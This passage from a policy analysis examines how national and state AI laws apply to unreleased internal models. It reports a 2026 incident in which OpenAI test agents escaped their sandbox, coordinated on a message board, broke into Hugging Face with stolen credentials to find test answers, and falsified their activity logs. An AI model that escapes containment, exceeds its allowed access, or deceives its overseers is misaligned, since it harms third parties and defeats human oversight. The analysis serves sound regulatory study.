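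The UK's definition compares a model with "today's most advanced models" and doesn't require those models to be on sale. Model B might have been frontier AI before anyone built Model C. Read strictly, the definition excluded Model B as soon as Model C surpassed it inside a private laboratory, and neither the British government nor Model B's developer would have known. South Korea's requirement that a system use state-of-the-art technology could cause the same problem for a model above 10^26 operations. Compute thresholds have many faults, but whether a model meets one doesn't depend on what competitors have secretly built.

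### Model C before release

Nearly every leading model spends time in Model C's position. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Pistillo (2025) notes in the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before release.

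A model can also be riskier inside the company that developed it than outside. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that developers often let staff use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Such a model may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

California's law applies most clearly to Model C. The developer must send the state quarterly summaries and explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

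These duties are weaker than they sound. The law doesn't define "extensively", so the developer decides when ordinary experiments have become extensive use. The state receives summaries without the underlying test results and, as Kwon and Casper point out, has no independent way to check them. A model used only internally for six weeks could go on sale before the first summary mentioning it is due. The public doesn't see the summaries, because the statute, in Counsel Stack's edition, exempts reports on internal use from California's public records law.

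New York's law has nearly the same provisions, but it applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. Large developers must also register with the Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. Officials can use the registrations to see which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are using. California officials have to identify the companies themselves.

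Lawyers can argue either way about whether the EU's safety duties apply to Model C. The model has never been on the market, so the Act's exception for research and prototyping seems to apply. However, the preamble treats a model as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company can put a system into service "for own use in the Union", so on this reading the duties would apply if Model C's developer turned it into a coding assistant for engineers in its Dublin office. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than one that stretches the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market".

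The best counterargument is also in the preamble, which exempts a provider's own model when the provider uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company that used Model C to sort its own invoices could rely on this exemption. It probably doesn't apply to Model C's developer, which is using the model to build the next one and presumably means to sell that. The Act's separate exception for scientific research probably doesn't help either, because it covers only models built solely for that purpose.

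Pistillo adds a practical reason to include internal models. If the Act excluded them, it could still apply to simpler internal systems but not to the most capable ones. That is a good argument about what the law should achieve, but a court might still prefer the plain meaning of "market", and the issue remains open. Even if the Act covered Model C, the Code of Practice requires a detailed safety report only when a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper expect that until then the AI Office would mainly see the company's general framework and any incident reports.

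The measures in the remaining rows do little to cover Model C. South Korea's Act defines a developer as someone who provides AI to others. The June order offers the government access only ahead of a planned release, and Model C's developer plans none. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the developer to take part in testing, but its main sanction, a ban on release, would not affect a company that isn't releasing anything. Its daily fines could still apply if the company refused a request for the model, but the Energy Department would first have to learn that Model C existed.

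### The break-in at Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, to measure its models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated network whose only outside link was a service that fetched software packages. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained higher privileges and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in with the help of stolen credentials.

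About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave notes for one another, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site that summarises METR's investigation. Some agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days and gave the agents access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. It announced the breach on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible.

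A rule that applied only from release would have missed all of this. The agents could do harm without customers, and the test made harm more likely because OpenAI had removed the filters and was relying on the sandbox. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Which duties applied in July

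California's law was in force and was written for companies like OpenAI. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more tentative view in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The break-in injured nobody and did little damage, so only the law's category for models that deceive their developer could apply. That category excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it, and it requires a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way.

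The deception-based case for reporting grew stronger after both of these judgments. Arnold and Llerena noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but METR's findings about falsified logs came out in late August, after the hearing. The exception for tests probably didn't apply either. KQED says it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but it covers only tests meant to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking. The catastrophic-risk condition remains the hardest to meet because the damage was small. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it owed no report, though by September that conclusion was harder to defend than Snow's answer suggests.

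The reporting rule is poorly designed in any case, because the law requires a report only if an incident shows a greater risk of catastrophe, and officials need the report to find out whether it does. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced ability in fields such as hacking or biology, or reveal a safety failure, and would let regulators update the list. The Hugging Face break-in meets all three descriptions. OpenAI opposed California's stricter 2024 bill but now wants the state to strengthen the current law.

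Other parts of California's law did require OpenAI to follow its own safety framework and send the state summaries of its internal-use assessments. A framework can restrain a company before release if the company takes it seriously. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI found after the break-in that its unreleased Astra model had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI had set that threshold itself, and the state couldn't have required a stricter one.

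European law was clearer. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, requires reports of serious cybersecurity breaches throughout a model's life, including before release. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the Act, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, the exception for unreleased models couldn't have excused OpenAI's conduct with that model, though it might have excused its conduct with the other model.

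Bastians and Herbosch warn that future incidents may fall outside the European reporting duty. OpenAI filed no formal report on the later RubyGems security incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The Commission has tried to make reporting less daunting by publishing a template and stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

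California eventually turned to general laws not written for AI. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. General laws could apply to Models A, B and C alike because they don't depend on compute, release or a definition of AI. However, they usually take effect only after the damage, and a court may take years to decide what a developer should have done.

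### Should governments define AGI at all?

None of the laws in the table that require a developer to test, assess or report uses the term AGI. One side in the debate about definitions argues that rules should continue to avoid the term and name dangerous abilities instead, because those abilities will appear in systems that nobody would call generally intelligent. Sarma and colleagues warn that this will happen, and *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends policies tied to cyberattack, virology and automated AI research.

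Model A could help a criminal break into a hospital's network, yet any definition that requires human-level ability across most tasks would exclude it. Compute thresholds also exclude it, so this example counts against much existing law as well as against definitions of AGI.

But the June order, which sets its threshold by hacking ability, requires nothing of Model A's developer. Biden's order also named the automated discovery of software flaws in its definition, but it based the reporting duty on compute, so Model A's developer would have owed no reports. Naming an ability identifies the right model but does not impose a duty on its developer.

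The break-in at Hugging Face shows a second limitation. OpenAI was already testing for a named ability when its agents escaped. The test measured how well they could hack, but the harm came from their attacking a company without being asked to. A list of abilities therefore also needs a rule about conduct, such as a duty to report whenever an agent leaves its test environment. Model C raises a similar difficulty, because much of the concern about it is that it combines many abilities and is helping to build its successor.

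The other side worries about what governments have promised to do when AGI arrives. If a plan mentions AGI but doesn't specify what would trigger action, no official ever has to decide that AGI has arrived. The table shows this under Russia's "strong" AI, China's 通用人工智能 and the UAE's "general AI", where the last two columns read "Nothing" and "Nobody" for every model, including the strongest in existence.

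A trigger alone would not fix this. The June order has a trigger precise enough for the National Security Agency to apply, but it requires nothing of developers. OpenAI's charter also has a trigger, but doesn't say who decides when it has been met. The European Commission can fine Model B's developer without anyone deciding whether the model is AGI. The empty rows mainly lack an obligation, which a better definition of AGI wouldn't supply.

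The argument is stronger when it concerns governments' own conduct. Most of the laws in the table require companies to send reports, but provide only that the officials who receive them "may" act. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare contingency plans with concrete triggers for reconsidering them, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that has substantially automated more than half of AI research. A government could attach an obligation to either trigger without using the word AGI. For instance, it could require named ministers to meet within a week and publish a decision.

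Such triggers would also need careful drafting. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI wrote about 90% of the company's code. An official might conclude that AI had substantially automated the research, while the company could answer that people still chose the experiments. This dispute is narrower than one about whether a machine equals a human being, and records could help settle it. But the developer holds those records, and California's quarterly summaries cover catastrophic risk, not how much of the research AI does. A government that adopted the trigger would have to require companies to report AI's share of the research too, starting while the model was still used only inside the company.

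Sanders and Casar can't avoid a definition in this way. Their bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, and a court would have to decide what counts as superintelligence before punishing anyone for building it.
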